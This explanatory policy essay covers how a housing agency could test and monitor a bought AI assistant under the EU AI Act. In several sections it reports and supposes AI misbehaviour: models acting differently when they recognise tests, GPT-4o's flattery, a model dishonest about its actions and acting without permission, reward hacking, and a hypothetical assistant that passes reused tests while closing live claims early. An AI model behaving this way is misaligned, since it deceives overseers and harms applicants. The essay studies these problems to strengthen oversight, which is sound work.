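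The agency would also need software to detect the failures, because no caseworker can read 100,000 summaries. Detecting a misstated rent is easy if the correct figures are already in a database, but detecting a summary that makes an honest applicant sound evasive is much harder.

The method doesn't solve the problem of the new income form either. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test inputs and the live inputs come from the same source and differ only in number. The agency can use the forecast to estimate how badly the system will handle the worst of 50,000 leases like the ones tested, but not how it will handle a kind of document the agency has never received.

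### Tests that the model recognizes

In recent reports, developers have found that some models behave differently when they recognize a test, and running more tests doesn't necessarily solve this. If a model recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 10% are evidence of how it behaves in use. A clean run of 300 tests then counts as 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. If the model recognizes every test, a clean run sets no limit.

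The agency doesn't know the percentage, so it can't correct for it, though it can still trust a failure.

Tests for ordinary misreadings are much less affected by whether the assistant recognizes that it is being tested, because if it can't read a smudged payslip, recognizing the test probably won't help.

### Did the testers use the same product as the public?

A test can also give misleading results if the tested version isn't the one people use. This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026, after the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI products answer voters' questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter,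 for instance into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

To make the questions realistic, the testers used the exact wording of popular Google searches. But Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

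Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. In January 2024, testers put voters' questions to five models and judged half of the answers inaccurate. They, too, used developer interfaces, and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Companies also add features to the finished product. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now includes registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials. A test that bypassed the app could easily miss such a feature.

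But if the nonprofit is right about the web results, the missing safeguards made little difference. Sending the same questions through both interfaces on the same day would settle this. About 180 questions through each would usually be enough to tell an error rate of one in three from one in five.

The test also shows why it helps to choose the questions deliberately. Only about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concern elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). A random sample of 300 conversations would contain one or two of them, so even an error rate of one in three on those questions could easily go unnoticed.

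The housing agency could have the same dispute with its vendor. If it tests the underlying language model through a public chatbot, the vendor can fairly object that the assistant has different instructions and a document store. If it tests a demonstration copy with clean PDFs, it will miss any problems caused by its own blurry scanner. It needs to test the version it will use, with the same settings, on documents scanned on its own equipment.

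One way to do this is to run the assistant silently on new claims for a month before launch, without showing caseworkers the results. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study did something similar when they kept the old model running in the background to compare it with the new one. The agency would get about 4,000 current claims, and because caseworkers would decide them all anyway, someone would need to reread only the files where the caseworker and the assistant disagreed. If they disagreed on 5% of claims, rereading those 200 files at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours.

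A fault that causes a wrong mark in 1 claim in 1,000 would have about a 98% chance of appearing during that month, assuming the caseworkers get those claims right. The agency would still miss claims that the system and the caseworker both got wrong, and invented rents that didn't change the mark, unless it also read a sample of the summaries.

A silent trial works less well if the assistant will eventually write to applicants or close files. The agency could read the assistant's draft letters, but nobody would receive them, so the agency couldn't see how the assistant responds when an applicant replies that she has already sent the requested document twice.

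## Does the assessment still hold when the model changes?

Suppose the housing agency's silent trial goes well in September. The agency copies the results into its FRIA and launches the assistant in October. Those results describe one version of the product with one group of users. By spring, several things may have changed, and the agency would notice only some of them.

| What changes | Example at the housing agency | Who changes it | Can the agency see the change itself? |
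|---|---|---|---|
| The model | An update makes it agree more readily with caseworkers | The AI company | No |
| The standing instructions, or system prompt | The vendor asks for shorter summaries, and the assistant starts leaving out subtenants | The vendor | No |
| A safety filter | The filter blocks descriptions of violence, so the assistant skips a letter about an abusive partner | The AI company or the vendor | No |
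| The tools | The assistant can now write to applicants | The vendor | Usually |
| The users | Temporary staff who have never assessed a claim by hand start using it | The agency | Yes |

A change can improve performance. The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the first at every site in the 2026 study. But after any of these changes, the error rates in the FRIA are out of date.

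### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the training worked. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with a mix of signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it.

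The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

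The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as would be expected because it flattered them. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback and released it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon complained that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

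### What could an assessment from March have said?

Suppose a city let its caseworkers discuss claims with ChatGPT, and in March 2025 the city typed in 100 unfounded suspicions of fraud to see how often the model agreed. If the model agreed five times, the city could fairly have written "5%" in its assessment. That figure would have been right in March but could have been far too low on 25 April.

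Although the city couldn't have predicted this fault, since OpenAI didn't, it could have predicted that the model would change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. At that rate, a city planning three years of use should expect 15 updates. If one update in 20 introduces a serious fault, the chance of at least one in three years is 54%. In a good assessment from March, the city would therefore have dated the 5% figure, warned that it might not hold after the next update, and stated when it would repeat the test.

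It would also have needed to repeat the test often. A city that tested every Wednesday would have tested the older version on 23 April and again on 30 April, and missed the flattering one. At 200 claims a working day, its caseworkers could have discussed up to 800 claims with the faulty model between those two tests.

OpenAI promised to treat problems like this as a reason to block a launch, and it has done so at least once. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is encouraging for deployers, though a developer can only block a launch over faults that its tests find.

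### Seven weeks of trouble with Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three separate changes, which LeadDev dates as follows:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it faster.
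- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning, so that it seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the text between actions to 25 words. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

The software developer Willison (2026) points out that the models themselves did not cause the problems. A Claude Code user who had insisted on a fixed model version would still have had them. Companies building products on Anthropic's developer interface were not affected, so a vendor like the housing agency's would have escaped these particular changes. But the vendor could easily make similar changes itself.

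Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March. At first it struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its own staff's use of the tool reproduced the faults. A broader set of tests later showed that the 25-word instruction and a similar limit on final answers had lowered quality by 3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Although Anthropic had full access to the system and thousands of expert users, it did not resolve all the faults until 20 April.

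A deployer might not learn of such a change. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admits that it gave too little detail in its release notes. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT. InfoQ (2026) reports another complaint about Claude Code, that it hands tasks to a smaller, cheaper model more often than users expect, which is visible only in the detailed logs. One user said that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but may not show until three tasks later in an automated process.

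News of an update has to go through even more steps to reach the housing agency, because the AI company would have to tell the vendor, and the vendor would have to tell the agency. The vendor may not think two new lines in its own instructions are worth mentioning.

### Environmental follow-up

Dams and steelworks also change after assessors have predicted their impacts. Noble and Storey (2004), in *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA*, cite the Redcar steelworks in England, where design changes made 73% of the predictions obsolete. In a separate study of 30 British projects, the designs of 15 changed after the developer submitted the impact statement.

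Follow-up is supposed to deal with this. Canadian law at the time required authorities to consider whether a project needed a follow-up programme and, if it did, to ensure it happened. Noble and Storey report that follow-up was still rare and seldom done well.

The Hibernia oil platform off Newfoundland had a programme for checking its social and economic forecasts. When Storey and a colleague later tried to audit 86 of them, they found no monitoring data for 67 and inadequate data for another 11, which left eight. At the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan, the company had data on about 7,000 samples, but it had changed its procedure for testing fish three times and thrown away two years of results because of poor quality control. After more than a decade of monitoring, few of the fish data were comparable.

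Arts (2024), in *EA follow-up*, says follow-up is neglected because it costs money, brings the company little reward and could reveal something embarrassing. The results may also take years to arrive, and it may be hard to show what caused them. Noble and Storey add that companies want approval and so avoid admitting uncertainty beforehand, which makes it harder to justify a budget for checking later. The housing agency has a similar motive to skip monitoring, since an official who has just defended buying the assistant gains little from finding its mistakes.

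Adaptive management goes further than follow-up because the company is supposed to adjust the project as results arrive. These adjustments can limit the harm from a bad forecast. At Hibernia, the planners predicted 2,265 construction jobs for 1994, but the project needed 4,019. To protect the small towns nearby, the planners had chosen to house workers in a separate camp, and they had planned from the start how to enlarge it. The project largely avoided the social disruption that people had feared.

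More often, projects seem to promise adaptive management without doing it. *Assessing Adaptive Management in Alberta's Energy Resource Sector* (Olszynski, 2017) examined 13 mines and oil sands projects that had made this promise. Done properly, adaptive management is a cycle of six steps: define the problem, design a plan, carry it out, monitor, evaluate and revise. Almost all the steps were missing or incomplete at the assessment stage. Where regulators did require adaptive management, their terms were generally vague and looked unenforceable, and none of the projects had produced much learning. Yet about 90% of the projects on Canada's federal register mentioned it as part of their mitigation. Kwasniak (2010) describes a Canadian court decision that may help explain its popularity. The court read the federal assessment law to mean that adaptive management allows a project to proceed even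 when its mitigation measures are uncertain.

The Ekati diamond mine in northern Canada had better results. Its approval required an independent watchdog, which helped the company improve its monitoring considerably. The watchdog identified problems such as changing oxygen levels under the winter ice, and the mine's management improved as a result. Glasson's *Follow-up* (2022) collects other good examples from several continents.

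Project approvals now routinely mention monitoring. MacKay, James and colleagues (2024), in *Follow-up programs*, searched the conditions of 45 projects approved in British Columbia and Nunavut between 2007 and 2023. All 45 mentioned monitoring, 87% mentioned adaptive management and 60% mentioned follow-up. A word search can't show whether anyone did the work. MacKay and colleagues looked closely at a mine and a dam and rated both well, but two projects are a very small sample, and they work for a consultancy in the same industry. They also note that inspections tend to concentrate on construction, which usually ends long before the project does.

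### What EU law requires after launch

The deployer's monitoring duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended in 2026. The housing agency would have to monitor the assistant "on the basis of the instructions for use". If it has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the authority and suspend use. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

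The duty to suspend is strong, and environmental law seldom had anything so direct. But the Act doesn't specify how many wrong marks trigger it. The vendor also strongly influences what the agency looks for. If the vendor's instructions don't cover flattery, the agency could follow them carefully and never check for it.

Under Article 27(2), the agency must update its FRIA if it "considers" that one of the six listed elements has changed. The article sets no fixed review date, whereas Colorado's repealed law would have required a new assessment every year. A model update would most likely change item (d), the specific risks of harm, but the agency will know to update the FRIA only if it hears about the model update or notices the effects. If the agency substantially modifies the assistant, for example by adding a tool that closes files, Article 25 would make the agency the provider, with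 a developer's full duties.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act's definition also includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so wrongly cutting off a family's housing support might qualify. The developer has the main duty to report, and its deadline starts once it sees a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that would affect the investigation. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the authorities.

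The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns as one aim. This could work well for a fault that affects five families a year at one agency and 100 across the country. But each agency would first have to realise that the assistant caused its own five cases. The Commission originally expected reporting to start in August 2026, but there may be little to report until the other duties for these systems apply in December 2027.

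### A monitoring plan for the housing agency

The agency could do considerably more than the law requires at a moderate cost.

1. **Fix the version.** The contract names the model version and the vendor's instructions, and requires 30 days' notice before either changes. The Claude Code faults show why the instructions belong in the contract too. A fixed version also keeps its existing faults, and AI companies eventually retire old models, so the agency will have to accept an update sooner or later.
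2. **Repeat the same tests.** The agency picks about 400 old claims with known answers, including handwritten leases, letters in Tigrinya and some files with an unfounded suspicion of fraud. It runs them twice at the start, to see how much the answers vary by chance, and then every working day and before every announced update. Software can compare the marks and rent figures with the right answers. The procedure should stay the same, or the agency will end up with Rabbit Lake's fish data.
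3. **Reread a random sample.** Each week a caseworker who hasn't seen the assistant's output rereads 50 recent files. At 20 minutes a file, this takes about 17 hours.
4. **Record complaints.** Staff log each appeal by date and type of document, so that a manager can see 30 appeals about one landlord's lease. Users noticed both the GPT-4o and the Claude Code faults. Article 26 helps here, because the agency must tell applicants that it uses the assistant.
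5. **Decide in advance when to stop.** Arts's principles for good follow-up include clear performance criteria, set beforehand. The agency could suspend the assistant whenever the weekly sample contains four or more errors, and name the person who will do it.

Using the same claims every time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an update lowers accuracy from 90% to 87%. With new claims each time, the agency would need about 1,800 before the update and another 1,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With repeated claims, about 430 are enough if 4% of the answers go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right.

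The next table shows how the stopping rule would perform if the assistant normally makes errors in 2% of claims.

| True error rate | Chance that a week's 50 files contain at least four errors | Average wait before the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as normal | 2% | About a year, for a false alarm |
| 4% | 14% | About 7 weeks |
| 10% | 75% | Between 1 and 2 weeks |

The rule works well for a sudden failure but is slow to detect a modest one. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the assistant will make about 140 extra errors in those seven weeks. A larger sample would shorten the wait but take more of the caseworkers' time.

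Only the test before an announced update can reliably find a fault before anyone is harmed, and only if the vendor lets the agency try the new version during the notice period. The agency will usually discover other faults from live claims, after it has made some wrong decisions. These include faults caused by unannounced changes, misreadings of forms introduced after it chose its test claims, and bad letters to applicants.

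It may never discover some faults. A family that wrongly receives support has no reason to appeal, and one that is wrongly refused may give up without appealing. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would appear in the weekly sample about once every four years, and a single error wouldn't trigger the stopping rule.

Misaligned behavior could also escape the daily tests. A model might recognize the 400 old claims that the tests reuse and handle them properly, while closing live claims early to meet a target for clearing the backlog. Nothing in a live claim shows whether a caseworker will reread it later, so the weekly sample is better protection, as long as it includes claims the assistant has closed as incomplete.

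## Who could supply the missing knowledge about the model?

Even a careful housing agency will discover some of the assistant's faults only after making wrong decisions, though others may have known about them earlier. The AI company has test results, outside evaluators can sometimes examine the model's internals, and other agencies using the same assistant are finding mistakes in their own claims. The law requires few of them to tell the agency what they know, and some of the information reaches only the vendor.

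### What developers have to pass on

In the EU, the AI company gives information about the model to the vendor, which passes it on to the agency. The table lists the main rules, with Colorado's new law for comparison.

| Rule | Who informs whom | What they must provide | What the agency could still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | AI company to vendor | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, an outline of the training data | Error rates, which aren't on the minimum list |
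| AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers of components to vendor | The information and technical access that the vendor needs to meet its own duties, under a written agreement | A copy, since the agency isn't a party |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Vendor to agency | Instructions for use, including tested accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | Results for documents the vendor never tested |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer to deployer | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, notice of important updates | Limitations the developer doesn't know about |

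According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an AI company must give vendors enough information to understand what its model can and can't do. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that this information must include. A company could complete every item on that list without reporting how often its model invents a figure, although the broader duty arguably requires it to say something about it.

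The vendor's instructions to the agency should be more useful, because Article 13 requires them to include the accuracy the vendor measured and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. Like the FRIA, this duty starts in December 2027 for systems such as the housing assistant, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. The reported accuracy may cover only typed leases, but the vendor must also describe foreseeable risks, so the agency could argue that the vendor should have mentioned handwriting. Making that argument would help the agency much more before it signs the contract than afterwards.

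The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's deployer assessments, has two requirements that would help an agency. A developer must disclose when it withholds information its customer needs for the consumer notices the law requires. It must also give notice of updates that it knows, or should know, are likely to affect performance, including changes to the model's parameters and default settings. It must give notice of an update "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update.

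The Colorado law has gaps too. A company doesn't count as a developer if somebody builds its component into a decision system without the company's "actual knowledge". An AI company that rents out a general language model to thousands of vendors may often lack that knowledge, and the vendor would then have to describe limitations nobody had told it about. The law also leaves out tools that only summarize files for a person to review. If the housing assistant stopped marking claims and only wrote summaries, a rent figure it invented would probably fall outside the law, even if a caseworker relied on it.

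### What an agency can use from a system card

AI companies often publish much more about their models' behavior than Annex XII requires, as Anthropic did in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. If the assistant ran on that model, the agency could use the card to decide what to test, but it couldn't copy the card's rates into its FRIA.

| What the card reports | What the agency could do with it | What the agency still wouldn't know |
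|---|---|---|
| Output quality varies by language | Test letters in Tigrinya and Romanian before launch | How often the assistant misreads them |
| Erratic behavior, including an invented message, in fewer than 0.001% of monitored outputs | Tell caseworkers that invented details are possible | The rate for payslips and leases, since Anthropic measured its own internal work |
| Reward hacking in about 15% of runs on unfamiliar computer tasks | Refuse to let the assistant close files to meet a backlog target | Whether it would do anything similar with benefit claims |
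| A main audit mostly in English, with thin coverage of very long tasks | Treat Anthropic's reassurance as weaker for other languages and long cases | What an audit of those cases would have found |

The agency would have to find out which model the vendor uses and whether the card describes that version. It would also need somebody who can read a long technical document and recognise that a result about computer tasks matters to a housing office. A national body could do that reading once, on behalf of every agency.

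Not every company publishes so much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of disclosure and reported an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41. Part of the fall is because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. The other nine averaged about 49.

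Some companies did become much less open by this measure. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, which is mildly encouraging for an agency that buys through a vendor.

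The index predates August 2026, when the EU gained the power to enforce its disclosure rules, so the next edition could look different. It is also only a rough guide for the agency. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, but the agency could do very little with those facts and would gain more from a page of error rates by document type.

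### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators working for the EU can now get far more access to a model than any vendor can. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission demand a general-purpose model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can also ask for everything the developer's employees can use, and can inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can appoint outside experts after checking their independence and their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

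Casper and colleagues said a rigorous audit needs this kind of access. Elsewhere, evaluators mostly depend on the access a developer agrees to give. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models by agreement with the companies that make them.

The EU's evaluators will mostly look for "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as loss of human control. An evaluator studying whether a model could evade its operators will probably never test it on a Romanian lease. The evaluators' work could still help uncover misaligned behavior, which the agency is badly placed to find itself. If an evaluator learned that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every agency using that model would have reason to trust its own clean test results less.

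So far the Commission's AI Office has mostly been collecting information. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules, including by fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, but it prefers to start with technical discussions, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

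The office may not have enough staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office is also still working out who should evaluate models and what they may publish. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July workshop on scoring evaluators for skill and independence, including freedom from the developer's financial influence. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the office announced another workshop, for January 2027, on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work at an AI company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's.

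The questions for that workshop include when a developer may delay or black out part of an evaluator's report, and whether the report should then indicate if the missing part affects its conclusions. The answers will determine how much a deployer can learn from embedded evaluators. A finding of no serious problem is much less informative if nobody outside the company can see which tests the evaluators ran.

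Information can also go the other way, to the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a complaint tool and a separate reporting channel for companies that build on somebody else's model. If the housing assistant's vendor files a formal complaint that leads to proceedings against the AI company, the Commission must hear the vendor's views before dropping the case. The agency has no such right to be heard, so it would do better to persuade the vendor to complain.

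### What other agencies know

Together, other agencies may have the best evidence about ordinary errors, even though they can't see inside the model either. Suppose 50 agencies use the same version of the assistant, and each tests it on 300 old claims, four of which include a letter in Tigrinya. The assistant misreads 25% of those letters, compared with 2% of other documents.

| | Letters in Tigrinya | Errors expected if the rate were the normal 2% | Errors expected at the true rate of 25% |
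|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 4 | 0.08 | 1 |
| All 50 agencies | 200 | 4 | 50 |

A single agency has a 32% chance of seeing no error in its four letters. If it sees one, it could reasonably blame bad luck, since four letters would contain an error about 8% of the time even at the normal rate. But nobody who saw 50 errors in 200 letters would blame luck. The agencies have already run the tests, so the only extra work is recording the results in the same way and adding them up.

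Pooling works only if the agencies use the same version of the model with similar settings and agree on what counts as an error. An average can also hide local problems. For example, the first Epic sepsis model worked much worse at some hospitals than at others, which an average would not have shown. The pooled record should therefore show each agency's results as well as the total.

An incident database takes less work, because agencies report only failures. But it can't show how common a fault is, since twelve reports of invented rents could come from 10,000 claims or from a million, and the agencies that look hardest will report the most. Public databases of AI incidents also draw heavily on news coverage, and a wrongly refused housing claim rarely makes the news. Still, if all twelve reports mentioned handwritten leases, every other agency would know what to test next.

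Shared figures from live claims could also help reveal misaligned behavior. Suppose the assistant starts closing claims as incomplete to reduce the backlog, and the share of claims closed this way rises from 4% to 6%. An agency looking only at its own figures might blame a confusing new form or the summer holidays. If 30 agencies with the assistant see the same rise, and 30 similar agencies without it don't, the assistant is the most likely cause. This comparison doesn't require anyone to observe the misbehavior directly, and it works even if the model can detect tests.

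Agencies have reasons not to share their files. The files contain personal data, the contract may restrict what agencies can publish about the product, and managers dislike reporting their own mistakes. Agencies could avoid the privacy problem by sharing counts instead of files. The EU could make this fairly easy, because public bodies already have to enter a summary of each FRIA in an EU database. If the summary included the model version, the number of documents tested and the errors by type of document, anyone could add up the results across agencies.

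### Tiering: a broad assessment first, then local ones

Agencies could also divide the work by tiering, as US regulators did for drilling in the Gulf. In tiering, local assessments build on one broad assessment. Biovalue's *Tiering of Environmental Assessment in spatial planning* (2025) quotes a definition of tiering as the "deliberate, organized transfer of information and issues" between levels of planning.

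County Clare in Ireland used a broad assessment to help decide which areas could take wind farms. A company that proposes one in a suitable area doesn't need to reassess whether the area is suitable, but it must study the landslide risk and any archaeological remains at its own site. The broad assessment can also cover effects that no single project would reveal, such as what twenty wind farms together would do to the landscape.

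This seems to suit AI well. People with access to the model could assess it once, and each deployer could then assess its own use. The housing agency wouldn't have to work out whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested, and the AI company wouldn't have to learn about Irish or Romanian leases.

The record of environmental assessment is less encouraging. In *Tiering of Environmental Assessment*, González Del Campo, Thérivel and Malepe examined nine broad Irish assessments and 12 project assessments that should have built on them.

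| What the project assessment took from the broad one | Projects, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The choice of site | 9 |
| Mitigation measures | 4 |
| Which effects to study | 2 |
| Monitoring measures | 2 |

A company that accepts the site from the broad assessment avoids the work of comparing alternatives, but mitigation and monitoring cost it money. Companies may have picked the convenient parts, but the broad assessments were also part of the problem, since only one of the nine linked its monitoring to particular projects. González Del Campo and colleagues were looking for examples of good practice, so ordinary assessments are probably worse. *Ripe for decision* (Therivel and González Del Campo, 2021), an international review, concluded that assessors use tiering only sporadically.

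The most worrying result for AI is that four of the nine broad assessments identified gaps in the data that neither level then filled. The plan for the Shannon estuary, for example, named bird surveys as a priority but left them for a later review or for individual projects. Each level can reasonably expect the other to collect the data. MMS had a similar problem with the Macondo well, when it relied on a broad statement that had never considered a very large spill there.

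Timing and poor communication also cause problems. Some projects start before the plan that should guide them, and a broad assessment may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. The people who write the two kinds of assessment often don't talk to each other. The researchers also interviewed 14 experts from other countries, none of whom gave an example of effective monitoring at either level.

### Tiering for a language model

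With a bought assistant there would be three levels, because the vendor's instructions and document store can add faults of their own.

| Level | Who assesses it | A question for this level | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI company and outside evaluators | Does the model act differently when it recognises a test? | Known faults, and conditions that nobody has tested |
| Product | The vendor | Do the standing instructions make it leave out subtenants? | Error rates by type of document, for a named version |
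| Use | The housing agency | How often does it misread our handwritten leases, and what happens to the family? | Errors and incidents, reported back to the vendor |

The AI Act already imposes duties at all three levels, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a list of the questions that one level leaves for the next. Without such a list, the AI company can write that performance on handwriting may vary, the vendor can repeat this in its manual, and the agency can copy it into the FRIA, without any of them measuring the problem.

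American practice suggests a way to avoid this. One expert told González Del Campo and colleagues that a broad US assessment can set rules for later projects, such as consulting the wildlife agency whenever a project comes within half a mile of a wetland. An AI company could likewise tell deployers to test at least 200 handwritten documents before using its model on them, even if it doesn't know the error rate itself. Therivel and González Del Campo also stress that the lower level must explicitly acknowledge what it receives. The agency could do this by listing each open question in its FRIA with either a test result or "we don't know".

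Timing would be a bigger problem for models than for wind farms. County Clare's wind strategy covered six years, while OpenAI updated GPT-4o every few months. A broad assessment of a model may be out of date before most deployers read it, so somebody would have to repeat at least the main tests after every update and tell deployers what had changed.

"Tiered" also has another meaning in AI policy. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This is a sensible way to save money, but it doesn't by itself give deployers any information.

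### Who should have which duties?

One position is that deployers should keep the main duty to assess, because they know the setting. A 2% error rate may be harmless in a tool that sorts office mail but disastrous in one that decides who keeps their home. An AI company can't study every use of a general model. If the law relied entirely on developers, a housing agency might also treat the vendor's certificate as proof that the assistant is safe and stop looking for mistakes.

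The argument for moving the duties to developers is also strong, because only a developer can change the model and one good test can serve every customer. If a vendor checks 3,000 documents at ten minutes each, the work takes 500 hours, or five hours for each of 100 agencies. If each agency checked 300 documents itself, the agencies would spend 5,000 hours altogether, and each would get a less precise result. But a vendor with only two customers would have to charge each of them for 250 hours, and might drop the product instead.

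Cost was the main objection to Colorado's original law, which put duties on both developers and deployers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes extensive industry pushback, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, and the governor's own complaint about a "complex compliance regime". The legislature responded by dropping the impact assessments but kept developers' duty to share what they know, which costs much less than learning something new. However, a duty to disclose "known" limitations gives developers little reason to look for more.

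Companies also object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. This is a serious concern for model weights and training methods, which a competitor could copy. The Colorado law protects such secrets, and the EU binds its outside experts to confidentiality. The objection is much weaker for test results, because a competitor learns very little about how to build a model from knowing that it misreads handwritten leases. However, a developer may have good reason to withhold a weakness that fraudsters could exploit.

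Most lawmakers have divided the duties in some way. Mantelero describes the AI Act as mainly a product-safety law that pays limited attention to fundamental rights. But he notes that rights assessments have a role in several of its procedures, not only in Article 27, and argues that the FRIA must fit with the conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. On that view, the developer should consider people's rights while it can still change the design, and the deployer should do so again for its own setting. The deployer's assessment could then build on the developer's.

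Liability could give both developers and deployers a reason to help supply the missing knowledge about the model. In discrimination cases under Colorado's new law, courts will divide responsibility according to each party's fault, and a contract can't make one party pay for the other's discrimination. But these rules don't cover errors that affect everyone equally.

Dividing the duties doesn't settle who measures the error rate on handwritten leases. The agency has the leases and the vendor controls the system, so they could measure it together. The agency could remove the names from 500 old leases, record the correct rents, and give 400 of them to the vendor. The vendor would test the current version and every update on these leases and report the errors. The agency would run the other 100 itself, in case the vendor had tuned the system to the 400 it had seen. The agency would have to put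 all this in the contract, because neither Article 13 nor Article 27 requires it.
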